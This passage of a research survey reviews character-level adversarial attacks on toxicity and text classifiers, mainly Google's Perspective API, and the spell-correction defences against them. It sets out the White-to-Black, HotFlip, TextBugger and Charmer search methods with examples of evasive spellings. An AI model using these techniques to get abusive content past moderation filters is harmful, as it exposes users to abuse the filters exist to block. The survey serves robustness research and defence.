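Hosseini's team checked Perspective's scores while making their edits. In *White-to-Black* (2019), Gil, Chai and colleagues asked whether an attacker could prepare the edits without querying Perspective. They trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company had released. They then ran a white-box attack on it, using the model's gradients to find the most damaging character to replace.

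They ran the attack on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded every replacement. Then they trained a second network to imitate the attack. This network predicts which character in a comment to change and what to replace it with, and repeats this until the comment passes. It doesn't need the attacked model's gradients, and it ran 19 to 39 times faster than the original search. On their own classifier, the best version needed about 5 replacements per comment, compared with 56 for random replacements.

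Finally, they altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer rated them toxic, and submitted the results to Perspective. An average of five replacements per comment lowered the average score from 0.9 to 0.67. The score for "This article sucks" fell from 0.93 to 0.22 when it was changed to "This article xuxks".

Gil and colleagues report that Perspective misclassified 42 per cent of the altered comments. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and in between as uncertain, and the 42 per cent includes the uncertain comments. A site that sent everything above 0.5 to a moderator would have caught some of these. But the attacker never adjusted an edit after seeing Perspective's response, and one who did could probably have got more comments through.

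Readers had little trouble with the altered text. Five people judged 150 sentences and rated 87.6 per cent of the altered toxic sentences as toxic, compared with 89.8 per cent of unaltered ones. These sentences came from a different version of the imitating network, however, so the check doesn't cover the exact edits that Perspective received.

### Retraining and a model that reads bytes

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, and an outside test from December 2020 shows how much it had improved. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote thousands of short sentences, each designed to test one ability of a hate speech detector. They tested Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5.

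Perspective caught 98.6 per cent of plainly spelt expressions of strong hatred. It caught fewer hateful sentences when the spelling was disguised or faulty: 88.7 per cent with swapped letters, 80.1 per cent with missing spaces, 74.3 per cent with missing letters, 74.0 per cent with spaces between letters and 68.2 per cent with leetspeak. Two BERT classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained for comparison did worse on all five. But the researchers had not searched for the most damaging spelling of each sentence, and the missing spaces merged only some words, as in "Deathto all", rather than a whole comment.

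Perspective had become better at handling misspellings, but it evidently still usually failed to account for how negation changes a sentence's meaning. It correctly passed only 3.8 per cent of sentences in which a negation makes a hateful statement harmless, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

Jigsaw's larger change was a model that reads bytes and has no fixed vocabulary of words or word pieces. *A New Generation of Perspective API* explains how it groups them. At each position i, the model considers the blocks of one, two, three and four bytes that contain that position. It gives each block a score, and a function called softmax turns the four scores into weights P that add up to 1. The model then mixes the blocks' vectors X in those proportions:

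mixed vector at i = P(1, i) × X(1, i) + P(2, i) × X(2, i) + P(3, i) × X(3, i) + P(4, i) × X(4, i)

Averaging neighbouring positions then halves the length of the sequence, which reduces the remaining computation. Unlike a word-piece tokenizer, the model can adapt its grouping to new kinds of text because it learns how to score the blocks during training.

To test the model on disguised text, its developers listed readable substitutes for every letter. An "a" could become "4", "@" or "/\", and any vowel could also become an asterisk or disappear. They then replaced each letter in a set of English news comments with a fixed probability between 0 and 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, a five-letter word has a 17 per cent chance of staying intact (0.7⁵).

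The test measured how well each model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. On unaltered text, the new model was about level with the earlier Perspective and two other models. It beat all three at every level of disguise, though its scores also fell as the disguise increased. After further training on text with 30 per cent of its letters disguised, it scored 86.0, as high as it had on unaltered text. A small multilingual model that reads word pieces, given the same training, scored 84.5, which was 2.1 points below its result on unaltered text.

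This supports Gröndahl and colleagues' case for character-level models, though 1.5 points is a modest advantage. The developers say their substitutions don't represent what real attackers do. The replacements were also random, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would resist someone who watches the score and keeps the changes that lower it.

On 9 December 2021 Jigsaw introduced the new model for ten languages that Perspective had not supported before, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. English stayed on an older model, with the new one available as an experimental score, and Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages to the new model later. On English comments from Perspective's own traffic, the new model ranked comments slightly less well than a BERT model built for the purpose, scoring 97.7 against 98.2.

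### Scores that nobody can check

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure makes an old problem permanent. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to request an earlier version or a full record of the changes, so a published score came from whichever version was running that day. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all.

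In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test language models. Perspective had scored 21,744 of them above 0.5 in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. Rescoring the output of 37 language models also changed their order in a well-known toxicity ranking, and one model moved up twelve places.

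Some of the largest changes involved disguised words. The score for an opening that ran several words together, including a swear word, rose from 0.15 to 0.64, and the score for one that wrote "a*s" with an asterisk rose from 0.23 to 0.67. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and for "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. The 2020 model may have given unfamiliar words high scores, which would help against disguised insults but also produce false alarms. Pozzobon and colleagues picked these examples because their scores had changed so much, so they don't show how well the 2023 model handled disguised words in general. They suggest, however, that the 2018 attack of removing spaces might have worked less well by then.

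The attacks on Perspective therefore tested particular models that outsiders could no longer query once Jigsaw had replaced them. To make the 2017 respellings less effective, Jigsaw may have trained the model on misspellings, changed its design or done both, but the scores alone don't show which. The published figures also don't show whether Gil's attack was stronger than the "love" attack, because the two used different comments and thresholds and may have been run on different versions of the model.

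Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and have asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves. The saved scores will let researchers check some of the older work on ordinary comments, but they will be of little use for studying attacks, because an attacker needs scores for new spellings. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody will be able to test a new disguised spelling on Perspective after December.

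The parts of these studies that didn't rely on Perspective are easier to repeat. Gröndahl and colleagues used freely available detectors and datasets and offered their attack code to other researchers on request. Gil and colleagues published their code. Other teams can still test whether character-based detectors resist typos better than word-based ones, and this time they could train both kinds on the same texts.

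## Algorithms that search for the most damaging typo, 2018 to 2024

Hosseini's team found spellings that fooled Perspective by trying them one at a time. Researchers soon wrote programs to automate the search. The harm done by typos that nobody chose is a useful baseline for judging what such a search adds.

### Typos that nobody chose

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested programs that translated TED talks into English. They made synthetic errors by rule, for example by swapping two inner letters of each word or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays, and substituted one wherever a talk contained the correct spelling. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation from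 0 to 100.

| Language and what the model reads | Clean | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | All letters shuffled | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, characters grouped by word | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| German, characters grouped by word | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| German, characters only | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| German, word pieces | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |

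Natural errors look milder than keyboard typos, but they also affected fewer words. Belinkov and Bisk gave every word a keyboard typo but had natural misspellings for only about 40 per cent of the words in the French and German test talks.

Training on one kind of error barely helped with the others. The French model scored 42.6 on swapped letters after training on them, but only 4.9 on keyboard typos and 16.4 on natural errors. The makeup of natural errors may explain this. In a sample of about 40 from German, 34 per cent came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32 per cent were missing letters. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), however, reports that training on a mixture of four kinds of synthetic error recovered between 20 per cent (Czech) and 50 per cent (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural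 errors.

Translation models have since become much less sensitive to typos. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) estimated how many points each model would lose on COMET, another measure of translation quality, if every word had two neighbouring letters swapped. From English to French, an older model trained only on that language pair would lose 71 points and GPT-3.5 only 4.5, though their scores on clean text were about one point apart. Size alone doesn't explain the change, because of two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, one would lose nearly as many points as the older model and the other far fewer.

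All of these typos were random. Somebody trying to get past a classifier will look for the typo that does the most harm.

### HotFlip: estimating every replacement at once

A program could find the most damaging single-character replacement by trying them all. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that means running the classifier 13,800 times to choose one edit. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way to estimate the effect of every replacement from one forward and one backward pass through the model.

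Ebrahimi and colleagues use a white-box attack on models that read characters. Such a model represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character being represented is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b, which they call a flip, therefore subtracts 1 from the entry for a and adds 1 to the entry for b.

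The attacker wants to raise the loss J, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct category. The backward run computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each entry grew slightly. The estimate for a flip is the difference between two gradient entries at the same position:

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

A toy classifier might add up a weight for the character at each position and turn the total, z, into a toxicity score with the logistic function. If z is 1.5 for "idiot", the score is 0.82 and the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. In a model this simple, each gradient entry is the character's weight times the score minus 1, which is −0.182 here. If the weights in fourth position are 2 for "o", 0.5 for "e" and −1 for "0", their gradient entries are −0.365, −0.091 and 0.182.

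| Flip | Estimated rise in loss | New z | New score | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" to "idi0t" | 0.182 + 0.365 = 0.547 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| "idiot" to "idiet" | −0.091 + 0.365 = 0.274 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The estimates are too low because they follow a straight line where the true loss curves upwards. They still rank the two flips correctly, and the attacker needs only the ranking. In a deep network, even the ranking can be wrong. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) altered every word of its German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

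HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of flips. Inserting an "x" into "idiot" to make "idxiot" changes the third character from "i" to "x", the fourth from "o" to "i", the fifth from "t" to "o" and the empty sixth place to "t". A deletion also causes a series of flips, because it shifts the remaining letters to the left. HotFlip adds up the estimates for the flips in a series and divides the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, because longer series would otherwise tend to get larger totals.

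Several edits may work well together even if none of them is the best on its own, so HotFlip uses beam search. At each step it keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes new gradients for each, and extends them by another edit. It ranks the results by the sum of the estimated effects of their edits. The number of model runs grows with the number of edits and the number of texts kept at each step, but not with the length of the text or the size of the alphabet.

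Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a classifier that sorted news items into four topics. HotFlip could change up to 10 per cent of the characters but was not allowed to produce a word already in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of items even when success required 90 per cent confidence in the wrong topic. When the required confidence was lowered to 50 per cent, it changed 4.2 per cent of the characters on average. In one item about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news, at 57 per cent, to science and technology, at 95 per cent. The changes barely affected people's ability to identify the topic, with median accuracy of 87.5 per cent on clean items and 85.7 per cent on altered ones.

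The result complicates Gröndahl's case for detectors that read characters. Unlike a whole-word model, a character model computes a separate vector for each unfamiliar spelling, and some of these vectors are close to that of the wrong word. After HotFlip changed "past" to "pas!t", for example, the nearest words included "pasture" and "pastor". Character models may cope better with typos chosen without knowledge of the model, but they may also give an attacker who knows the gradients more ways to change their output.

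### DeepWordBug and TextBugger: ranking words by their scores

Outsiders could see Perspective's scores but not its gradients. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, a method that uses such scores to rank words by importance and then misspells the top-ranked ones.

They tried four ways to rank the words. Let F be the model's score for the category it predicts:

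- Replace-1: F(whole text) − F(text with word i replaced by the unknown token)
- Temporal head: F(words 1 to i) − F(words 1 to i−1)
- Temporal tail: F(words i to n) − F(words i+1 to n)
- Combined: temporal head + λ × temporal tail, where λ is a fixed number

The whole-word toy classifier from earlier scores "you are an idiot" at 0.82 with "idiot" and 0.18 without it. Replace-1 therefore gives "idiot" a score of 0.64 and every other word 0. The two temporal scores suit models that read a text word by word, because they measure what a word adds to the text before or after it.

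DeepWordBug then swaps two neighbouring letters in each top-ranked word, or replaces, deletes or inserts one at random. It doesn't check which misspelling works best. This hardly matters against a model that takes whole words as input, since almost any misspelling becomes the unknown token. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the length of the text.

Gao and colleagues allowed 30 single-character edits per text and tested eight collections of news, reviews, questions and email. Against the word model, the most effective ranking, temporal tail, cut accuracy by an average of 68 per cent of the original figure. On the Enron emails, which the model had to classify as spam or legitimate, accuracy fell from 96.4 to 25.8 per cent. A character model's accuracy fell by an average of 49 per cent with the Replace-1 ranking. But 30 edits is a lot for a short text. The news items averaged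 41 words, so the attack could misspell about three quarters of the words in an average item.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, chose the misspelling as carefully as the word. Their black-box method goes through these steps:

1. Submit each sentence separately, drop those that the classifier puts in a different category from the whole text, and start with the sentence that has the highest score.
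2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn and rank the words by how much the score falls.
3. Make five variants of the top word: a space inside it ("f oolish"), a missing inner letter ("folish"), two swapped inner letters ("fooilsh"), a lookalike or neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), and a word with a similar meaning ("silly").
4. Keep the variant that lowers the score most, then move on to the next word until the classifier changes its answer.

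The method stops if a separate language model scores the altered text's similarity in meaning to the original at 0.8 or less. It can also replace whole words, so its results don't reflect typos alone, but on toxic comments it used that option least and swapped in lookalike characters or neighbouring keys most.

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on Wikipedia comments against three commercial services and two classifiers they had trained with IBM's and Facebook's tools. For comparison, they also ran DeepWordBug, set to alter 10 per cent of the words.

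| Toxicity classifier | DeepWordBug's success rate | TextBugger's success rate | Words TextBugger altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM classifier | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

TextBugger fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services every time on IMDB film reviews. On shorter reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, it fooled Amazon's 95.7 per cent of the time and Microsoft's 96.8 per cent. Li and colleagues report how long the attack took instead of the number of queries. Altering a comment to fool Perspective took 103 seconds on average. The steps above would require at most about 70 queries, plus one for each sentence, to alter three words in a typical 55-word comment.

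An attacker could sometimes fool a classifier without querying it. Li and colleagues altered comments until they fooled a simple classifier of their own, and 38 per cent of the altered comments also fooled Perspective. Gil's team reported a similar rate, 42 per cent, for edits prepared on their own model, although the two teams counted success differently.

In a study with 297 online workers, people assigned 94.9 per cent of the altered texts to their original category, compared with 95.5 per cent of unaltered ones. They spotted only 30 per cent of the errors TextBugger added. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a competing attack, reports that TextBugger altered more than 59 per cent of the words on average, and 98 per cent of the web addresses in a collection of tweets. It concludes that TextBugger's success rate is an overestimate. The share of words is far higher than in Li's own tests,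 which used other texts and models. The objection about web addresses still holds, because a spammer gains nothing from a message whose link no longer works.

### Charmer: choosing the position and the character

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words once, at the start, and choose a word before choosing how to edit it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, which instead ranks individual positions in the text and ranks them again after every edit. Charmer is also a black-box attack that needs the classifier's scores.

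Charmer first adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so "Hello" becomes _H_e_l_l_o_, with 11 positions. Replacing the contents of one position can then produce any of the three kinds of edit in Levenshtein distance. Changing one letter to another is a substitution, filling an empty slot is an insertion, and emptying a letter's position is a deletion.

To find the positions that matter, Charmer puts a space in each of them in turn and records the loss:

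loss = highest score of any wrong category − score of the correct category

If a position already holds a space, Charmer removes it instead. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss, tries every character and a deletion at each, and makes the edit that raises the loss most. It stops when the loss reaches zero, which means a wrong category scores as high as the correct one. Otherwise, it stops after 10 edits, or 20 for news items.

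The film-review sentences in the tests averaged 214 positions. For a sentence of that length and an alphabet of 70 characters, Charmer uses 214 queries to test the positions and another 1,420 to try 71 options in each of 20 positions. Trying every option in every position would take about 15,200 queries for a single edit and roughly 230 million for every pair of edits. Charmer's smaller search may miss pairs of edits that only work together.

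The table compares the attacks on BERT. Edits are the average Levenshtein distance between the original and the altered text.

| Attack | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: edits | News topics: success | News topics: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 60.5% | 11.8 |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 50.9% | 19.8 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 98.5% | 3.7 |

Charmer did almost as well on RoBERTa. A faster version that tests only one position per edit also fooled Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open language model from 2023, on 95.5 per cent of film reviews, with an average of 2.6 edits. DeepWordBug succeeded on 50.8 per cent and TextBugger on 41.9. The model's larger size and broader training did not protect it from chosen typos, but it is now several generations old. The altered texts were also much less effective against models other than the one Charmer had queried.

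Abad Rocamora and colleagues wanted to challenge the belief that spelling correction makes character attacks easy to stop. Earlier tests of such defences had imposed five rules on the attacker, partly to keep each word readable. They tested their attack, Charmer, with all five rules and then with one removed at a time, against a spelling corrector and against a defence that gives similar spellings the same code.

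| Rule the attacker may break | Success against the corrector | Success against shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99% | 98% |
| Leave the first character of a word alone | 99% | 89% |
| Leave the last character of a word alone | 94% | 72% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 75% | 1% |
| Edit each word only once | 74% | 5% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

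The rule about lowercase letters is the hardest to defend for moderation. Someone who types "1diot" or "id iot" breaks it, and readers still understand the word. The rules about first and last letters have some basis in research on reading. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a sentence can keep its meaning even if one word becomes unreadable. That is often true of a film review, but an insult usually depends on one word. Unlike HotFlip, Charmer also allows edits that produce real words, so it could turn "not" into "now" and change what the sentence means. Its altered film reviews averaged 0.90 out of 1 on a measure of sentence similarity, which doesn't rule out such cases.

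The four methods differ mainly in what the attacker must know and how many attempts they need.

| Method | Access | Edits | Queries | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | White-box, with gradients | Replacement, insertion, deletion | For each edit, one forward and one backward run per text in the beam | Character-based news classifier |
| DeepWordBug | Black-box, with scores | Random swap, replacement, deletion or insertion in chosen words | At most proportional to text length | Word-based and character-based classifiers |
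| TextBugger | Black-box, with scores (also a white-box version) | Space, deletion, swap, lookalike or neighbouring key, similar word | About 70 for a 55-word comment | Commercial sentiment and toxicity services |
| Charmer | Black-box, with scores | Any replacement, insertion or deletion, including spaces | About 1,600 per edit for a film-review sentence | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2, Vicuna |

### How much worse is a chosen typo?

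Gao and Li both compared their methods with choosing words at random. In Gao's tests, 30 edits to random words cut the word model's accuracy by an average of 7 per cent, while the same number of edits to words chosen by the method cut it by 68 per cent. On toxic comments, Li's team misspelt a tenth of the words at random and fooled their own classifiers at most 1.4 per cent of the time. The white-box version of TextBugger altered about the same share of words and succeeded 82 to 95 per cent of the time.

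The contrast in Gao's tests may be exaggerated. On news items, 30 random edits lowered the word model's accuracy only from 90.5 to 89.3 per cent, which is hard to believe if they changed three quarters of the words. On spam, where 30 random edits changed about a sixth of the words, accuracy fell from 96.4 to 67.8 per cent.

Results for single edits to film-review sentences are easier to compare. In the *Adv-BERT* experiment, one typo in a random word made BERT misclassify about 7 per cent of the sentences it had previously got right, and one typo in the most influential word raised that to about 26 per cent. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached 64 per cent with one edit by also searching for the most damaging position and character. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the teams used different copies of BERT and different rules, but choosing the word seems to account for less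 than half of the effect of a full search.

Choosing which letters to change matters much less when the attacker can alter the whole text. In the translation experiments by Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, a random attack and a gradient-based attack each changed every word they could. Replacing random letters left the French model with a BLEU score of 7.0, and replacing letters chosen with the gradient left it with 4.3. When the attacks swapped letters in German, the random one did slightly more damage. The gradient helped far more when the goal was to remove one particular word from the translation and leave the rest intact. That goal is closer to that of somebody who wants to hide one insult in a readable comment, though such a person rarely gets hundreds of scored attempts.

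### Later searches

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later applied this kind of search to language models that answer mathematics and general-knowledge questions step by step. Their program picks important words, samples typos for them and keeps the most damaging one. Typos found on open models also lowered the performance of much larger closed models, which suggests that resistance to random typos, of the kind Peters and Martins measured, doesn't guarantee resistance to typos chosen to do damage.

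Training a classifier on the typos these searches find can make it more resistant to them. Training on HotFlip's flips reduced the attack's success rate from 98 to 69 per cent, while training on random flips reduced it only to 96. Training BERT on Charmer's edits cut Charmer's one-edit success rate from 64 to 20 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered text fell from 92.4 to 87.2 per cent. Charmer is also slow to run during training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore replaces it with a search that tests a fixed number of edits per sentence, and uses that search to train the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

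HotFlip's gradient estimate is still used for whole tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses it to narrow the vocabulary to 50 candidate tokens for each position, then runs the model on those candidates to measure the actual change in loss. For every replacement it accepts, it also tries a random token at the same position. This is a stricter comparison than Gao's or Li's, where the positions differed too.

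Most of these methods assume that text is written in an alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that Japanese writers usually type sounds and let software convert them into characters, so typical errors are wrong conversions, missing voicing marks or small kana in place of large ones. A search that only inserts, deletes and replaces letters would miss many of these errors.

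## Correcting the spelling before classifying, 2017 to 2022

If a program turns "idoit" back into "idiot" before the classifier reads it, even a classifier whose vocabulary contains only whole words will give the comment the same score as if it had been spelled correctly. Lee and Ng had tried this on spam in 2005. Several teams returned to the idea after Perspective's failures in 2017, partly because an operator can put one corrector in front of any number of classifiers without retraining them.

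A corrector also gives an attacker a new target. If it changes a misspelled insult into a harmless word, the insult will get past the classifier, however good the classifier is. A fair test therefore lets the attacker look for misspellings that defeat the corrector and the classifier together, which many tests from these years did not do.

### Why an ordinary spell checker fails

A spell checker looks up each word in a dictionary and, if it finds no entry, suggests the entries with the shortest edit distance from the word. That suits someone writing a letter, who makes mistakes by accident and can reject a bad suggestion. A moderation system has to accept the top suggestion, and the mistakes in the text it checks may be deliberate.

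*Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested spell-checkers on 2,380 comments in which the most toxic word had been given up to two random edits. PyEnchant, a free spell-checking library, restored 48 per cent of the words, and a checker based on Google's search engine restored 32 per cent. PyEnchant turned one misspelt swear word into the surname "Fuchs". Dictionaries often leave out abusive words and slang, and a checker can't restore a word missing from its dictionary.

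Even if the dictionary has the right word, another may be just as close to the typo. "Stupd" is one edit from both "stupid" and "stud". *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues) counts 26 dictionary words one character away from "like". Long jumbled words are even harder to correct because the right word is many edits away. In a test reported in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016), the spell checker Enchant changed a jumbled "Cambridge University" to "Brigade Nerviness".

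A spell checker also misses any misspelling that is itself a word. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* gives the example of "duck", which can mean the bird or disguise a swear word. Someone with a copy of the checker can also try misspellings of an insult until the checker outputs something harmless, then keep using that misspelling.

### First letter, last letter and an unordered middle

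Sakaguchi's team took their design from the 2003 paragraph about jumbled words. Their network doesn't see the order of a word's inner letters. It receives three lists of numbers: one marks the first letter, one counts the letters in the middle, and one marks the last letter. "University" becomes

U | e 1, i 2, n 1, r 1, s 1, t 1, v 1 | y

"Idiot" and "idoit" are both represented as a first letter "i", a last letter "t", and a count of one each for the inner letters "d", "i" and "o". The network receives the same input for both, so swapping inner letters has no effect. An extra or missing inner letter changes only one count.

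The network processes the sentence word by word, keeping information from earlier words, and gives each entry in a 10,000-word vocabulary a probability. The most probable entry is the correction. After training on about 40,000 sentences with added errors, it restored 99.0 per cent of words with shuffled inner letters (compared with 57.2 per cent for Enchant), 96.7 per cent of words with an extra letter (Enchant 88.5) and 85.7 per cent of words with a missing letter (Enchant 37.0). Words with a missing letter are the hardest to restore because information is lost. For example, "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss".

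Most of the remaining errors on shuffled words involved pairs such as "form" and "from", or "there" and "three", which give the network identical input, so only the context can separate them. Other limits matter more for moderation. The network relies heavily on the first and last letters, so "1diot" removes one of its best clues. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) also point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that the tests covered only words in the network's vocabulary. The network labels any other word "unknown", and the words an attacker cares about are often rare.

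### What to do with an unknown word

Pruthi and colleagues put a semi-character network in front of classifiers that sorted film-review sentences into positive and negative. They trained the network on 8,544 reviews. About 5 per cent of the words in the test reviews had never occurred in them, so the team tried three ways of handling a word that the network labelled unknown:

- **Pass-through:** give the classifier the word as written, misspelling included.
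- **Background model:** ask a second network, trained on 54,000 other reviews with a vocabulary of 78,000 words.
- **Neutral word:** replace the word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.

The background model gave the most accurate corrections, but it did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. They take a sentence, misspell one word in every way the attacker may use, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier after correction:

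sensitivity = average of (number of different inputs to the classifier / number of misspelt versions)

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "dreadful". One corrector restores eight and leaves the other two unchanged, so the classifier may receive three different sentences, and the sensitivity is 3/10. Another corrector restores only seven but replaces each of the other three with "a", so the classifier can receive only two different sentences, and the sensitivity is 2/10. An attacker needs just one sentence that the classifier gets wrong, and the more accurate corrector leaves two faulty sentences to try instead of one.

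To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues attacked the corrector and classifier as a single system. The attack tried every swap, deletion, insertion and neighbouring-key replacement until the classifier's output changed. For two edits, it kept the single edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most, then searched the other words for a second. It did not change the first or last letter of any word, words under four letters, or common words such as "the". The table gives the results for BERT.

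| Defence | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline, a free spell checker | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Network with pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Network with background model | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Network with neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

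Using the neutral word led to slightly more mistakes than pass-through but preserved 7 more points of accuracy after one edit. Its lead over the background model is much smaller, at 2 points after one edit and half a point after two, so the argument for sensitivity depends mainly on the comparison with pass-through. Against swapped letters alone, the accuracy of the network with the neutral word stayed at 88.3 per cent with zero, one or two edits, as its design guarantees.

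The experiment also adds to the dispute over character-based classifiers, because Pruthi's team trained several kinds of classifier on the same reviews. One edit lowered the accuracy of an undefended word-based classifier by 21 points, a character-based one by 38 and BERT by 45. Gröndahl's team had found character-based detectors more resistant, but only to random typos. An attack that searches for the most damaging edit, as HotFlip does, has more to choose from against character and word-piece models, because different misspellings give them many different inputs.

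People still recognised the sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews. Film reviews, however, are an easy test for a corrector that replaces unrecognised words with a neutral word such as "a". A review usually contains several words that show its sentiment, so the classifier can do without one. An abusive comment may contain only one insult, and replacing it with "a" hides the abuse from the classifier. The neutral word seems safe for moderation only if the network's vocabulary covers the insults that matter.

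### Lists, context and denoising

A moderator who already knows which words matter can search for disguised copies of them. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google’s language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put such a filter in front of Perspective. It searched each comment for 23 toxic terms, allowing for lookalike symbols, separators and repeated letters, and replaced any match with the plain spelling.

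They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and generated 1,000 random disguises of each at two settings. "Idiots" became "!d10ts" at the lighter setting and "i;;d-I0t_5" at the heavier. Perspective alone gave average scores below 0.5 to 18 of the comments at the lighter setting and 22 at the heavier. With the filter, the average was within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the lighter setting and 20 at the heavier. Processing took about twice as long.

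Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano had drawn up the list from the toxic words in those same 24 comments, so it included every word the filter had to find. The filter could not undo swapped letters. A second filter, for negation, deleted "not idiots" from "they are NOT idiots" and lowered the score from 86 to 25 per cent. Apart from such negated insults, the test contained no harmless comments, so it can't show how often the first filter would find an insult that wasn't there.

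Gong's corrector needs no list of insults. It collects the dictionary words that are closest to the misspelling in Damerau–Levenshtein distance and picks the one that best fits the neighbouring words. Each word has a vector, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. For a candidate c and the p words on either side, the method finds the weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors that comes closest to the candidate's own:

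misfit(c, p) = min over weights a of ‖Σ aᵢvᵢ − v(c)‖² / ‖v(c)‖

It does this for p from 1 to 4, divides each result by p so that near neighbours count for more, and adds them up. It then picks the candidate with the smallest total. In "the stu*pid and stubborn administrators", the word "stubborn" is a clue that the disguised word is an unflattering adjective.

This restored 84 per cent of the disguised words in comments and 79 per cent in spam, compared with 71 and 64 per cent for Ekphrasis, the best existing tool in the comparison. But the edits were random, and none was chosen to create a misspelling that could be wrongly corrected to another word that also fits the context.

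Both methods give the classifier corrected text. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* instead gives the toxicity classifier vectors from the last layers of a trained denoising model. These vectors can still reflect some doubt about whether a word such as "duck" is meant literally. The model reads each word's characters together with the surrounding words and learns to predict the original word from a disguised one. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos trained it on web text and comments in which they had disguised 70 per cent of the words.

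Their attack was designed for users who can't query the classifier. It searched each comment for 50,000 words that a simple model had linked to toxicity in public comments. It then scrambled each match, swapped in lookalike letters or replaced the word with a similar one from the dictionary. It also repeated a harmless part of the comment at the end. The table shows the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that each classifier caught.

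| Classifier | Unaltered comments | Attacked comments | Attacked comments, after training on attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 60% | 77% |
| Denoising model | 89% | 60% | 73% |
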